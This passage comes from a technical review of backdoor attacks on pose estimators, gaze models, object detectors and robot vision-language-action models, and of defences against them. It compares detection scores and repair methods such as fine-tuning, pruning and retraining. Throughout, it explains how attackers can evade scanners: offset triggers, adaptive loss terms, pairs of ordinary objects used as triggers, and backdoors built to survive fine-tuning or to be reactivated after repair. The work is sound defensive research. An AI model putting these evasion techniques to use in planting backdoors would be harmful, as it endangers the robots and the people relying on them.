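r = (1/d) Σⱼ Varᵢ[angle(F(xᵢ′), wⱼ)] / Varᵢ[angle(F(xᵢ), wⱼ)]

F is the part of the network that produces the features. An r near 1 means the angles are as spread out as on clean images, and an r near 0 means they are tightly concentrated.

The generator can cheat, however. When Du and colleagues ran the search on a gaze model whose trigger was a red square in the bottom-right corner, the generator ignored the corner and altered the eyes. A gaze model that cannot see the eyes gives much the same answer for everyone, whether or not it has a backdoor. To prevent this, DRMGuard calculates how strongly each pixel affects the output, scales these values to a map T between 0 and 1, and mixes the original image back in:

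xᵢ′ = G(xᵢ)·(1 − T) + xᵢ·T

The pixels that matter most stay close to the original, so the generator has to make its larger changes elsewhere in the image. This may make a trigger on those pixels harder to find, though no one has tested this. For the bracket robot, such a trigger could be a sticker on the bracket itself.

Finally, DRMGuard flags the model if the average change is less than 3% of the total pixel value of the brightest clean image. The model's average output on the altered images also estimates the attacker's target, and in the gaze tests this estimate was close to the real target. The defender can then retrain the model on the altered images with correct labels.

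Both papers assume that the defender has a small set of correctly labelled images, but only the retraining uses the labels; the loss does not. This is an advantage for a robot, because trigger-free photographs of a bin are much easier to obtain than the measured poses needed to label them.

### Results on faces

Du and colleagues tested DRMGuard mainly on MPIIFaceGaze, which has 45,000 images of 15 people. The models output two angles that describe where a person is looking. For each attack, they trained ten clean and ten backdoored models. They compared DRMGuard with the adapted Neural Cleanse and an adapted FeatureRE, a classifier defence that looks for triggers through a set of neurons in the model's internal features.

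The table gives the ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a method assigns a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen backdoored model than to a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Attack | Adapted Neural Cleanse | Adapted FeatureRE | DRMGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (red square) | 0.270 | 0.730 | 1.000 |
| Input-aware (trigger differs between images) | 0.300 | 0.560 | 1.000 |
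| WaNet (slight warping of the image) | 0.940 | 0.560 | 1.000 |
| Clean Label (red square, only on images already near the target) | 0.005 | 0.545 | 1.000 |
| All four together | 0.379 | 0.599 | 1.000 |

A score of 0.005 means that the adapted Neural Cleanse nearly always found a smaller trigger for the clean model than for the backdoored one, which is much stranger than a score of 0.5. Reversing its verdict would correct that row but make the WaNet row much worse. Du and colleagues do not explain the result. Perhaps a search that can choose its own target tends to settle on an output that any gaze model gives after a small change. FeatureRE failed because it never found a change that made the outputs agree.

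DRMGuard's perfect scores mean that every backdoored model needed a smaller change than every clean one. The 3% threshold still misclassified one of the ten clean models as backdoored for each attack, so the accuracy was 95%. A defender with a single downloaded model has no other models to rank it against and depends entirely on the threshold.

*SecureGaze* is a later paper by the same four researchers, with the same loss and region weighting under a different name. It claims to be the first defence for gaze estimators and does not cite the DRMGuard paper, which had already tested gaze models. Its results are useful because it used twenty clean and twenty backdoored models per setting, but they do not independently confirm DRMGuard's. The next table compares the two papers on WaNet backdoors.

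| Dataset | DRMGuard: backdoored models caught | DRMGuard: clean models flagged | DRMGuard: accuracy | SecureGaze: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPIIFaceGaze (gaze) | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 95% | 92.5% |
| ColumbiaGaze (gaze) | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 70% | not tested |
| Biwi (head pose) | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Pandora (head pose) | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 85% | 100% |

The tests used few models. A method that catches only 74% of backdoored models would still catch ten in a row about one time in twenty. In a larger test on MPIIFaceGaze, DRMGuard caught 29 of 30 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 5 of 30 clean ones.

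The improvement on Pandora may come from a higher threshold. *SecureGaze* raised the threshold from 3% to 5% for head pose, which would catch more backdoored models, and DRMGuard's only errors on Pandora were backdoored models it missed. The paper does not explain how the researchers chose the new value.

The 3% threshold is two standard deviations below the mean of the average changes for ten clean gaze models. If the values follow a normal distribution, as assumed in the paper, only about 2% of clean models should fall below it. In the tests, 3 of 20 clean models did on MPIIFaceGaze and 2 of 20 on GazeCapture, a larger set of photographs taken with phones and tablets. A company with a new type of pose estimator would have to train its own clean models to set a threshold, and if it can do that, it has less need of a downloaded model.

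DRMGuard's accuracy was 95% when the model had two triggers with two different targets, and 100% on ResNet34, a deeper network. On MobileNetV1, a smaller network suited to a robot's on-board computer, it missed three of ten backdoored models.

### What happens without each part

DRMGuard flagged all twenty models as backdoored, including the clean ones, when either the angle term or the region weighting was removed. Without the weighting, the generator erased the eyes. Without the angle term, it failed to make the outputs agree, so it ended up changing the images very little.

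The second failure exposes a weakness in the final test. DRMGuard checks only how small the change is, so a search that has achieved nothing looks the same as one that has found a tiny trigger. Also requiring the outputs to agree would be an obvious remedy, though neither paper reports trying it. (The explanation of errors in *SecureGaze* seems to have this backwards. It blames missed backdoors on the generator keeping its changes small, but small changes are exactly what get a model flagged.)

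Accuracy also depends heavily on λ₂, the weight on the angle term. On MPIIFaceGaze, accuracy was 75% at λ₂ = 600, 95% at 800 and 100% at 1,000. Du and colleagues used 100 for head pose but give no rule for choosing the weight, so it is unclear what value would suit a bracket. The number of clean images mattered less: halving it from 10% to 5% of the dataset (about 2,250 images) reduced accuracy from 95% to 90%.

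### An attacker who knows the method

An attacker who trains the model can try to avoid the concentrated angles. Du and colleagues simulated this by adding a term to the attacker's training loss that pushes the ratio r towards 1. With a weight of 0.02 on that term, DRMGuard's accuracy stayed at 95%. The average distance between the output and the attacker's target rose from 1.51 to 5.71 degrees.

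*SecureGaze* also tested a weight of 1.0, and detection accuracy fell to 67.5%. If the same three clean models caused false alarms as before, half of the twenty backdoored models went undetected. The paper calls this attack ineffective because the outputs were 10.8 degrees from the target on average. But they were also 12.8 degrees from the truth, while an ordinary model's error on clean images is roughly 2 degrees. The attacker has lost precise control, but the model is still badly wrong whenever the trigger appears, which is enough for someone who only wants a robot to miss its part.

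*SecureGaze* acknowledges that a larger trigger might also get past the fixed threshold. The red square in these tests covers 0.8% of the image, but a banana like the one in *6DAttack* could easily take up several times that share of a robot's view.

### White tape on a face

*SecureGaze* also includes a test with a physical trigger. The researchers trained a gaze model on images with a white square pasted onto the face, using a straight-ahead gaze as the target output. Four participants then sat in front of a webcam with white paper tape on their faces and followed a red square around the corners of a 24-inch monitor. With the tape on, the model's output stayed within 1 to 2 degrees of the target on average, wherever they looked. Without it, the average distance from the target was 10 to 19 degrees, as expected for people looking at the corners.

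After the researchers retrained the model with the reconstructed trigger, its outputs followed the four corners again even with the tape on, so the reconstruction was close enough to the real tape to be useful. But this result comes from one model, and the paper gives no detection rate for a group of clean and physically triggered models. The accuracy figures above therefore apply only to digitally inserted triggers.

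### Why an offset backdoor would probably escape

All of these tests used fixed targets, and DRMGuard's main signal depends on the target being fixed. Suppose a pose estimator is used on brackets at depths of 40, 60 and 80 cm. The table shows the depths it would output with no trigger, with a fixed-target backdoor that always gives 50 cm, and with an offset backdoor that adds 10 cm.

| Case | Reported depths (cm) | Variance of the depths (cm²) | Difference from clean output (cm) | Variance of the difference (cm²) |
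|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 40, 60, 80 | 267 | none | 0 |
| Fixed target | 50, 50, 50 | 0 | 10, −10, −30 | 267 |
| Offset | 50, 70, 90 | 267 | 10, 10, 10 | 0 |

Adding a constant to a set of numbers does not change their variance, so the offset trigger leaves the first term of DRMGuard's loss unchanged. The second term rises because the trigger changes some pixels. The angle term is unlikely to help either, since nothing would make the angles concentrate while the outputs remain this spread out. A generator that found the real trigger would therefore have a higher loss than one that left the images unchanged.

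DRMGuard would probably treat such a model as clean, because its search for a change that forces the outputs to agree would find only a large one. This inference from the loss has not been tested, and the search might happen to find some other weakness in a backdoored model. Until an experiment settles this, the ROC-AUC of 1.000 is no evidence of protection against backdoors like the one in *6DAttack*.

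The last column of the table suggests a natural variant of the method. Instead of the variance of the outputs, the generator could minimise the variance of the difference between the triggered and clean outputs:

(1/d) Σⱼ Varᵢ[fⱼ(xᵢ′) − fⱼ(xᵢ)]

This is zero for the offset backdoor and large for the fixed-target one, so a defender would need to run both searches. Neither Du and colleagues nor *SecureGaze* tests it. It also has some problems that the original does not, though these are again inferences.

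The generator could reach a loss of zero by leaving every image unchanged, because the difference would then be zero for all of them. To prevent this, the loss would have to enforce a minimum shift, say 2 cm, and the search would not cover smaller offsets.

A harder problem is that a correct pose estimator also has offset "triggers", small image changes that shift its output by a nearly constant amount. If the generator makes every bracket look slightly smaller, a good model should report every bracket as slightly further away. But no legitimate small change makes a good model report the same depth for every bracket. The defender could allow changes only outside the bracket's outline, which would still cover triggers like a banana on the rim of the bin but would miss a sticker on the part.

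For orientation, the search would have to compare the rotations that take clean outputs to triggered ones, because subtracting angles is not enough. It would have to try both the camera's axes and the object's, since the attacker could have used either. It would also need a replacement for the angle term, which was essential to DRMGuard.

Even for fixed targets, DRMGuard would need changes to work on a bin of parts instead of faces. It was tested on cropped images of single faces, with networks that end in one simple layer with two or three outputs. PVNet derives pose from keypoints, so the search would have to work on those instead. DenseFusion also takes a depth image, so the generator would have to alter both images consistently.

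### Scanning object detectors

Object detectors have class labels, so reconstruction can work much as it does for classifiers, but the number of combinations makes it difficult. A backdoor might make the detector mislabel objects of one class as another when they are near the trigger. A detector with 80 classes has 6,320 possible pairs of original and target class, each with many possible boxes to attack.

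The largest test of this approach comes from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Competing teams submitted scanners, and the organisers ran them on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) states that classifier scanners such as Neural Cleanse took an average of 50 hours per detector, when the limit was ten minutes.

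A scan with ODSCAN, a tool from one of the teams, took only a few hundred seconds. ODSCAN uses the model and a few clean images to find the most suspicious pairs of classes. For each pair, it places a patch near objects of the first class and adjusts the patch so that the model labels the surrounding boxes as the second class. After a few steps, it drops most of the boxes and focuses on those where the model's confidence in the second class is rising. The patch must stay a polygon, which rules out faint changes spread over the whole image.

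The last step is to decide whether the patch is a real trigger. This is hard because some patches can change more than half of a clean detector's detections, while an imperfect reconstruction of a real trigger may change only 50–70%. ODSCAN therefore uses the confidence of individual boxes as well as the success rate.

ODSCAN's average accuracy was 0.94 on 594 detectors from two rounds of the competition, about half of them backdoored. Six classifier scanners adapted for detectors averaged 0.61. ODSCAN also came first in the harder round, which used several datasets and architectures, with a ROC-AUC of 0.926. Reese and colleagues warn that trigger reconstruction in general assumes a small and consistent trigger. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) adds that ODSCAN and a similar method, Django, both need access to the model's internals.

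ODSCAN did far worse in the tests reported in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Twelve of the test settings used backdoors that affect the whole scene, for example by filling it with phantom objects or making everything disappear. ODSCAN labelled every model in these settings clean. Half of them were, so its accuracy was 50%. Such attacks don't involve a particular pair of classes, which is what ODSCAN looks for. Some of the triggers were also chessboard patterns, while ODSCAN searches for a single-colour patch. Even in 18 further settings, which included the more local attacks from *BadDet*, its average ROC-AUC was only 0.58. These are a competitor's tests, but they show how much the TrojAI results depend on the kinds of backdoor in the competition.

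DistScan, the alternative that Wang, Zhao and colleagues propose, detects backdoored models without reconstructing a trigger. An object detector first produces many candidate boxes, then discards duplicates and weak ones. DistScan runs clean images through the model, counts how often each class appears among the candidates, and compares these shares with the class shares in the training data. In a backdoored model, the two sets of shares tend to differ even when no trigger is present. DistScan averaged 97% accuracy across the 12 whole-scene settings and a ROC-AUC of 0.87 across the other 18.

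The main accuracy figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers set the threshold on the same models they tested, though they also describe a way to set it from clean models alone. The method can also be sensitive to small changes in its settings. It ignores candidates with a confidence below 0.0005, and raising this cut-off to 0.001 reduced accuracy from 95% to 68% for Faster R-CNN on the COCO photographs.

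Neither scanner is designed to detect a backdoor that moves an object's bounding box without changing its class. ODSCAN looks for class changes, and DistScan ignores box positions because the training data provide no natural reference for them. DistScan would also have nothing to measure in a detector with only one class, such as brackets, because that class always makes up 100% of the candidates. Both limitations follow from how the methods work, but neither paper tests them.

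## Removing a backdoor by retraining or pruning the model

If a factory's pose estimator fails a backdoor test, the factory could train a new one, given enough data and time. It could instead repair the existing network, usually by fine-tuning it on clean data, retraining it on inputs that contain reconstructed triggers but have correct labels, or pruning it.

### What each repair changes

Fine-tuning continues the training. The defender feeds the network clean images xᵢ with correct outputs yᵢ and adjusts all the weights θ in many small steps of size η:

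θ ← θ − η · ∇θ (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ is the error on one image, and the gradient ∇θ is the direction in which the average error grows fastest. The formula does not include the trigger, so two networks that agree on every clean image have the same loss, even if one of them has a backdoor. For example, if a bracket estimator correctly reports 60 cm on a clean image, there is nothing to correct, regardless of what it would report with a sticker on the rim of the bin.

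Fine-tuning on clean images can leave a backdoor intact, as the last layer of a regression network shows. This layer computes f(x) = w·h + b from the features h. With squared error, the gradient for the weight wₖ is 2(f(x) − y)·hₖ, averaged over the images. If feature k responds only to the trigger, hₖ is zero on every clean image, so the gradient is zero and fine-tuning doesn't change wₖ.

Fine-tuning can still remove a backdoor by accident. When the response to the trigger depends on weights that clean images also use, adjusting those weights may disturb it. This is called catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses this effect to derive a condition for removing a backdoor completely from a classifier. The retraining task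 must be closely aligned with the backdoor task, so that the network forgets the backdoor, and unrelated to the clean task, so that it keeps its normal accuracy. Fine-tuning on clean images alone seems a poor fit for this condition, because it trains the network on the clean task.

Retraining on reconstructed triggers comes closer. The defender adds the approximate trigger to each clean image, keeps the correct label, and minimises

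Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ′), yᵢ)

where xᵢ′ is the image with the reconstructed trigger. The second sum stays large for as long as that trigger works, so the training steps now push directly against the backdoor. The first sum protects accuracy on clean images. All of this depends on the reconstruction being close enough to the real trigger.

Pruning sets the output of selected neurons to zero instead of training the network further. Fine-pruning selects the least active neurons, while adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) selects those most sensitive to perturbation. Both methods work only if the backdoor is confined to a fairly small group of neurons that the network can function without.

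### Why pruning fails on a fixed-target regression model

Suppose a classifier gives an image of a bracket scores of 5 for "bracket", 3 for "bolt" and 2 for "washer". If a single neuron responds to the trigger sticker by adding 20 to the "washer" score, the classifier labels the bracket a washer. Pruning that neuron restores the original scores and the correct label.

A regression network outputs a number instead of choosing between labels. If the attacker wants it to report 50 cm for every triggered image, brackets at 40, 60 and 80 cm need corrections of +10, −10 and −30 cm. One neuron that adds a constant cannot supply all three, since adding 10 gives 50, 70 and 90. The features that normally encode the bracket's depth must also stop varying with it. Du and colleagues argue that the backdoor therefore involves all the neurons in the last feature layer. Many of these neurons are also needed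 for normal predictions, so a defender cannot prune them without damaging the model.

The same arithmetic suggests that offset backdoors could be easier to prune, because one neuron could produce the reports of 50, 70 and 90 cm that an attacker with a 10 cm offset wants. This is conjecture, and a trained network may not store the offset in a single neuron. A shift along the bracket's own axes would need more than one, because its direction in the camera's view changes as the bracket turns. Du and colleagues used a fixed target in all their pruning tests, so their results don't show whether offset backdoors are easier to prune.

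### Repairing a gaze estimator

Du and colleagues compared four repairs on a gaze model with a WaNet backdoor, whose trigger slightly warps the whole image. The defender had 10% of the MPIIFaceGaze dataset, or 4,500 clean images. The table gives the average errors on triggered images in degrees.

| Repair | Distance from the attacker's target | Distance from the true gaze |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.31 | 15.90 |
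| Fine-tuning on clean images | 13.96 | 4.32 |
| Retraining on reconstructed triggers (DRMGuard) | 15.36 | 3.29 |
| Fine-pruning | 6.68 | 16.82 |
| ANP | 4.92 | 13.13 |

An unpoisoned model was off by 2.35 degrees on clean images, which is about the best a repair could achieve. Plain fine-tuning removed about 85% of the error above that level and DRMGuard about 93%, a difference of one degree. For that extra degree, the defender must first reconstruct the trigger. *SecureGaze* reports that this took 12 minutes on a desktop graphics card, while the retraining itself took 100 seconds. Another advantage of plain fine-tuning is that the defender can apply it to any model, including one that a detector has wrongly passed as clean.

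Fine-pruning moved the outputs more than five degrees away from the attacker's target but left them slightly further from the truth than before. ANP recovered less than three degrees.

The fine-pruning error of 16.82 degrees is hard to explain, because the original method ends with fine-tuning on clean data, and fine-tuning alone reduced this model's error to 4.32 degrees. *SecureGaze*, which repeats the comparison, describes fine-pruning only as removing neurons with low activations, so the result may come from pruning without fine-tuning, though neither paper confirms this. That would help explain why fine-pruning worked so much better on the human-pose models in *Invisibility Cloak*. ANP also did badly, and *SecureGaze* reports poor results for a third pruning method, RNP, so the argument against pruning does not rest on fine-pruning alone.

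Retraining on reconstructed triggers worked against other backdoors too. Across six kinds of attack on MPIIFaceGaze, Du and colleagues reduced the error on triggered images from 14.4–16.0 degrees to 2.5–4.6 degrees. Most of these figures also appear in *SecureGaze*, differing only in rounding.

The later paper also tests the repair on more datasets. The average error on triggered images fell from 25.2 to 1.10 degrees on Biwi and from 22.8 to 2.71 degrees on Pandora, both head-pose datasets. On XGaze, a gaze dataset with a much wider range of head positions, it fell from 44.5 to 2.97 degrees. Head pose is the closest of these tasks to estimating a bracket's pose, although it consists of three angles and doesn't include position. The paper gives no plain fine-tuning result for head pose, so it is unclear whether the reconstructed triggers were necessary there.

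A little of the backdoor may survive the repair, based on a test in which four participants wore white tape on their faces. The repaired model's outputs for them were on average 15.9, 16.6, 10.3 and 7.6 degrees from the attacker's target, slightly closer than the original model's outputs for the same people without tape (17.1, 18.9, 11.2 and 9.77 degrees). This could be a remnant of the backdoor or just a difference between recordings. The paper does not report how far the outputs were from where the participants were looking.

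Both error measures in these papers use only triggered images, so a repaired model could have lost accuracy on clean images without changing either measure.

### Retraining a poisoned pose estimator

Retraining on clean data was much less effective for the pose estimator that Guo and colleagues tested. They took a model trained on LINEMOD with 5% of the data poisoned and retrained it with varying amounts of clean data, measured relative to the original training set. The model's predictions moved away from the attacker's target, but the attack success rate (ASR) stayed the same. Guo and colleagues describe the remaining effect as an altered offset, which points in a different direction from the attacker's but is still consistent from image to image.

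If the attack success rate stayed at 100%, every triggered prediction was still more than 5 cm and more than 5 degrees from the true pose, and the bracket robot would miss every part.

The test is narrow, though, covering only one poisoned model at one poisoning rate. The paper does not identify the estimator, the object or the trigger. The estimator was probably PVNet, because it is the only one the main experiments pair with LINEMOD. The paper also omits the learning rate and the number of retraining steps, which matter because a short run with small steps would leave almost any backdoor in place. Guo and colleagues did not try pruning or reconstructed triggers.

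If the model was PVNet, its drift away from the attacker's pose is less impressive. In the main LINEMOD experiments at 5% poisoning, only 4% to 21% of triggered predictions were within the ADD limit of the attacker's target to begin with, and most triggered predictions were already wrong in some other way.

An all-or-nothing rate also hides partial recovery. If retraining had cut the position error from 30 cm to 6 cm but left the other errors above their limits, the ASR would still be 100%. The average of 4.32 degrees in the gaze tests could instead hide some images on which the backdoor still works fully. The two sets of results can't be converted into each other.

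### Why fine-tuning helped in one case and not the other

No experiment has compared the two cases directly, so the explanations here are conjecture.

The triggers are very different. Warping changes the whole face, including the eyes, so the network may detect it with features that it also needs for clean images. Fine-tuning would then disturb the backdoor. A banana or a mouse at the edge of the scene occupies its own part of the image and may activate features that matter little for the target object. Fine-tuning on clean images would barely change the weights behind those features. Du and colleagues could have tested this explanation with their red-square backdoor, but they report plain fine-tuning only for WaNet.

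The kind of target may also matter. A fixed-target backdoor has to suppress the features that carry the true answer, and training on clean images strengthens those features. An offset backdoor can leave the normal calculation intact and add a shift at the end. Better training on clean images would then improve the pose that the network shifts. The altered but consistent offset that Guo and colleagues describe would fit this explanation.

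A shortage of clean data is less likely to be the cause, since the attack success rate did not change when Guo and colleagues varied the amount. The cause could easily be the intensity of the retraining or PVNet's reliance on PnP, which may magnify any remaining keypoint error.

A researcher could separate these causes fairly easily by training two pose estimators with the same trigger and data, one with a fixed target and the other with an offset, and then fine-tuning both in the same way. Repeating this with a warping trigger would show whether the target or the trigger matters more.

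DRMGuard would probably not find the trigger of an offset backdoor, so a defender cannot rely on reconstructed triggers for retraining. One untested alternative is to paste many ordinary objects into clean images of the bin, keep the correct pose labels, and retrain on the results. If one of the objects resembled the real trigger, retraining would tend to weaken the backdoor. The defender would have to guess which objects to use, but an attacker who wants an inconspicuous trigger also has to choose from objects commonly found in a factory.

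### A backdoor built to survive fine-tuning

The gaze backdoors were not designed to resist fine-tuning, so their weakness against it may not carry over to backdoors made by an attacker who expects the user to fine-tune. An attacker can safely expect this with vision-language-action (VLA) models, which users routinely adapt to their own robot and tasks.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, present INFUSE, an attack that plants a backdoor in a VLA model before its release, only in parts that ordinary fine-tuning barely changes. They fine-tuned the models on clean data, as a user would, and compared INFUSE with BadVLA, an earlier attack not built to survive fine-tuning. The table shows the average ASR after fine-tuning.

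| Model and tasks | BadVLA | INFUSE |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-7B, simulated household tasks (LIBERO) | 31.7% | 95.3% |
| π0.5, the same simulated tasks | 45.2% | 85.9% |
| SpatialVLA-4B, simulated tabletop tasks (SimplerEnv) | 39.4% | 91.7% |
| OpenVLA on a real Franka arm, three tabletop tasks | 36.6% | 79.8% |

These rates measure lost performance. Write S for the backdoored model's success rate at its task and C for that of an unpoisoned model. Then, with a cap at 100%,

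ASR = (1 − S_trigger / C_trigger) · (S_no trigger / C_no trigger)

In one task on the real arm, knocking over an object, the backdoored model succeeded in 44% of runs without the trigger and 8% with it. The unpoisoned model succeeded in 46% and 45%, which gives an ASR of 78.6%. Even the unpoisoned model completed only 29.3% of its runs on average across the tasks. In the hardest task, picking an object up and putting it into a box, the backdoor reduced success from 18% to 2%, an ASR of 88.9%.

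The formula can also overstate what remains of a weak backdoor. On one group of LIBERO tasks, the fine-tuned BadVLA model succeeded in 75.5% of runs without the trigger and 67.8% with it, a drop of 7.7 percentage points. But its ASR was 22.9%, because the formula compares the triggered runs with an unpoisoned model that succeeded 95.5% of the time. Fine-tuning may therefore have removed more of BadVLA than the table suggests. INFUSE's backdoor more clearly survived fine-tuning, since the trigger reduced the model's success rate on the same tasks from 94.0% to 5.0%.

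A high ASR here means that the robot failed, not necessarily that the arm did what the attacker intended. Zhou and colleagues also plotted the path of the robot's hand with the trigger in view. Fine-tuning corrected only part of the deviation, and Guo and colleagues saw a similar result in their retrained pose estimator. Fine-tuning also did not restore the task on the industrial arms that Zhang and colleagues tested.

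INFUSE also withstood the other defences that Zhou and colleagues tried on OpenVLA-7B. Resetting up to 20% of the model's modules reduced its ASR only from 95.3% to 90.4%. Heavy JPEG compression of the camera images reduced it to 87.5%, and adding noise reduced it to 91.5%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that defenders look for modules that change unusually little during fine-tuning, but they do not test this. Many parts of an unpoisoned model also change very little, so this alone would not prove tampering.

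A more direct response would be to fine-tune those parts with larger steps than usual. This might weaken the backdoor, but it could also damage the general abilities the user chose the model for. This suggestion is an inference from the results and has not been tested.

### Backdoors that return after a repair

A low ASR after a repair does not prove that the backdoor is gone. Zhu and colleagues showed this for classifiers using the retuning attack, a test from earlier work that fine-tunes a repaired model for a few epochs (passes through the data) on a set with only a few poisoned samples. They applied it to models repaired by three methods, including ANP. The repairs had left the ASR low, but retuning raised it above 80% in most cases. Models that had never had a backdoor resisted the same treatment, so the repaired models must have kept some trace of the original backdoor.

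They also cite evidence that an attacker can sometimes reactivate a backdoor just by querying the model and using its outputs to work out how to change each image. Their repair method, BI-BAU, uses the condition they derived to search for image changes that resemble the backdoor's features, then retrains the model on them. They report that the ASR stays low even after attempts at reactivation. The basic version assumes a classifier with a known target class, while an extended version works without knowing the class. Neither version is designed for continuous outputs.

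For the bracket robot, the retuning result matters most if the factory keeps updating its model. Suppose the original backdoor came from a contributor of training images, and the factory repairs the model but keeps accepting that person's images. A handful of poisoned samples in the next update might then restore the backdoor far more easily than they could create one. I am extrapolating from classifiers here, since neither Du and colleagues nor *SecureGaze* tried to reactivate the backdoors in the gaze models they had repaired.

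## Detecting and removing triggers in images given to object detectors

A factory that cannot repair its model, or does not trust the repair, can still check each camera image before the robot acts on it. Checking the images given to the object detector is important because any error in its bounding box carries over to a pose estimator that works on the detector's crop.

Judging from how the stages connect, the backdoors that Chan and colleagues planted in detectors would affect the bracket robot in different ways. If the detector misses a bracket, the estimator gets no crop, and the arm may swing through space that the planner treats as empty. If the detector reports a bracket that isn't there, the estimator gets a crop of bare bin, and an estimator that always outputs six numbers will report a pose anyway. If the detector labels a bracket as a washer, the software may load the washer's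 3D model, and PnP will then match the keypoints to the wrong part.

Triggers were most reliable at creating phantom objects. A 9-by-9-pixel trigger did so in 95–98% of cases, depending on the detector and dataset. Triggers made objects vanish in 55–80% of cases and changed the class of the object they touched in 59–88%. A single trigger in the corner changed the class of 47–76% of the objects in the image.

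Fine-tuning on a different clean dataset cut the success rate of the class-changing backdoors to 14–18%, but phantom objects still appeared in 92–94% of cases and real objects still vanished in 51–63%. A factory that fine-tunes a downloaded detector on its own parts may still need to check live images for triggers.

### Mixing in clean objects

Chan and colleagues also proposed a check on live images, called Detector Cleanse. It applies STRIP's blending test to each detected box separately. The defender blends the contents of the box with a crop of some other, clean object and runs the detector again. The defender repeats this with 100 different crops and each time calculates the entropy of the class probabilities,

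H = −Σ p_c log p_c

where p_c is the probability the detector gives to class c. If the average entropy for any box is outside the range m ± Δ, where m is the typical value for clean objects, the defender rejects the image.

Both very low and very high entropy are suspicious. A trigger that creates a phantom object or changes an object's class keeps the entropy low, as in STRIP. A trigger that makes objects vanish suppresses the correct class without replacing it with another, which spreads out the probabilities and raises the entropy.

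Chan and colleagues tested the method on Faster R-CNN with 500 clean and 500 triggered images from VOC2007, a standard set of photographs with 20 object classes. At Δ = 0.3, accuracy was 91.0% for phantoms, 88.6% for class changes near the trigger, 87.3% for disappearances and 82.6% for class changes across the whole image. The reported false rejection rate was about 5% for every effect except whole-image class changes, and the false acceptance rate was between 4.1% and 7.7%. An adapted version of STRIP missed at least 30% of triggered images at the same false rejection rate.

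These figures are not quite consistent. With equal numbers of clean and triggered images, the error rates for phantoms (4.1% and 4.9%) would give an accuracy of 95.5%, not 91.0%. Either the reported accuracy is too low, or each error rate is a share of all 1,000 images and the real rates are twice as high. Even at the lower rates, the bracket robot would stop needlessly about 30 times an hour.

Speed is another problem. Chan and colleagues give no run time, but with ten brackets in view, the method would need 1,000 extra runs of the detector, which would take ten seconds per frame if each run takes 10 milliseconds. Altering all the boxes at once would cut this to about a second, but nobody has tested whether the method still works that way. Like DistScan, the method would also have little to measure in a detector trained only on brackets.

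### Changing the background and the foreground

*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (CVPR 2025) presents TRACE, a method that combines two tests. It needs only a collection of public images, with no access to the detector's weights or training data.

In the first test, the defender changes the background by blending the whole image with 30 unrelated scenes, one at a time and at low opacity, and records how much the detector's confidence in each object varies. Confidence in a real object depends partly on its surroundings, so the detector becomes less confident in a car when the blended scene suggests a volcano. Its confidence in a false object created by a trigger barely changes between scenes. The image's background score is the lowest confidence variance among its detected objects.

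Some ordinary objects are also very steady, notably stop signs, which all look alike. TRACE therefore compares each object with a reference picture of its class and ignores the object if the two are similar enough. A factory could have this problem constantly, since parts such as brackets are identical by design, and it would need good reference pictures of its parts in many orientations to avoid false alarms. This is an inference, as the tests used photographs of everyday scenes and synthetic traffic signs.

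The background test cannot find an object that has vanished, because there is no confidence to record. In the second test, the defender pastes stop signs at random places in the image over 50 rounds and records how confidently the detector finds them. On a clean image, this confidence hardly depends on the sign's position. Near a trigger that hides objects, it drops sharply, then recovers when the sign covers the trigger completely. Hidden objects may also reappear when the trigger is covered.

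TRACE combines the two results into one score,

σ(V_foreground) − σ(V_background), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

where V_foreground is the variance in the stop-sign test and V_background the variance in the background test. A triggered image should have a high foreground variance, a low background variance, or both, so the defender rejects images whose score exceeds a threshold.

The tests covered seven backdoor attacks, three datasets and three detectors. The next table gives the average ROC-AUC on COCO, calculated here for single images instead of whole models.

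| Detector | TRACE | Detector Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.900 | 0.657 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.849 | 0.633 |
| DETR (a transformer-based detector) | 0.824 | 0.635 |

Detector Cleanse did much worse here than in the paper that introduced it, but this comparison comes from the paper on a competing method. TRACE did worst against a backdoor that two ordinary objects activate together, such as a person and an umbrella, with a ROC-AUC between 0.75 and 0.82 on COCO. An attacker in a factory could use a similar pair, such as a glove and a screwdriver, without bringing in anything unusual.

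How often the robot would stop can't be determined from a ROC-AUC of 0.85 alone, but it can be roughly estimated from an F1 score, which combines missed triggers and false alarms. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection* reports an average F1 of 0.843 for Faster R-CNN on COCO. If half the test images contained triggers and both kinds of error were equally common, each error rate would be about 16%. The bracket robot would then stop needlessly almost 100 times an hour. A higher threshold would reduce these stops but let more triggers through.

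The recommended settings require about 80 runs of the detector per image, which would take 0.8 seconds if each run took 10 milliseconds. This time is calculated from the settings rather than measured, but the paper lists the added time as a limitation.

An attacker who knows about TRACE can train the backdoor to behave more like a normal object in both tests. The researchers tried this with several weights on the extra training term. At one setting, the ROC-AUC for disappearances fell to 0.576, close to guessing, while the backdoor still worked on 75.2% of triggered images, compared with 89.3% when the term had little or no weight. The paper concludes that evading TRACE weakens the attack too much, but a robot that misses three out of four brackets whenever the trigger appears still has a serious problem.

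Detector Cleanse and TRACE can only reject an image. If someone sticks the trigger to the rim of the bin, every new frame contains it and the robot stands still until a person finds the trigger. Detector Cleanse at least returns the position of the suspicious box, which would shorten the search.

### Corrupting, restoring and voting

Purification aims to keep the robot working. In *ODPure* (September 2026), Zeng, Duan and colleagues describe what they call the first input purifier for object detectors. Like TRACE, the purifier needs only the detector's outputs. It works in three steps.

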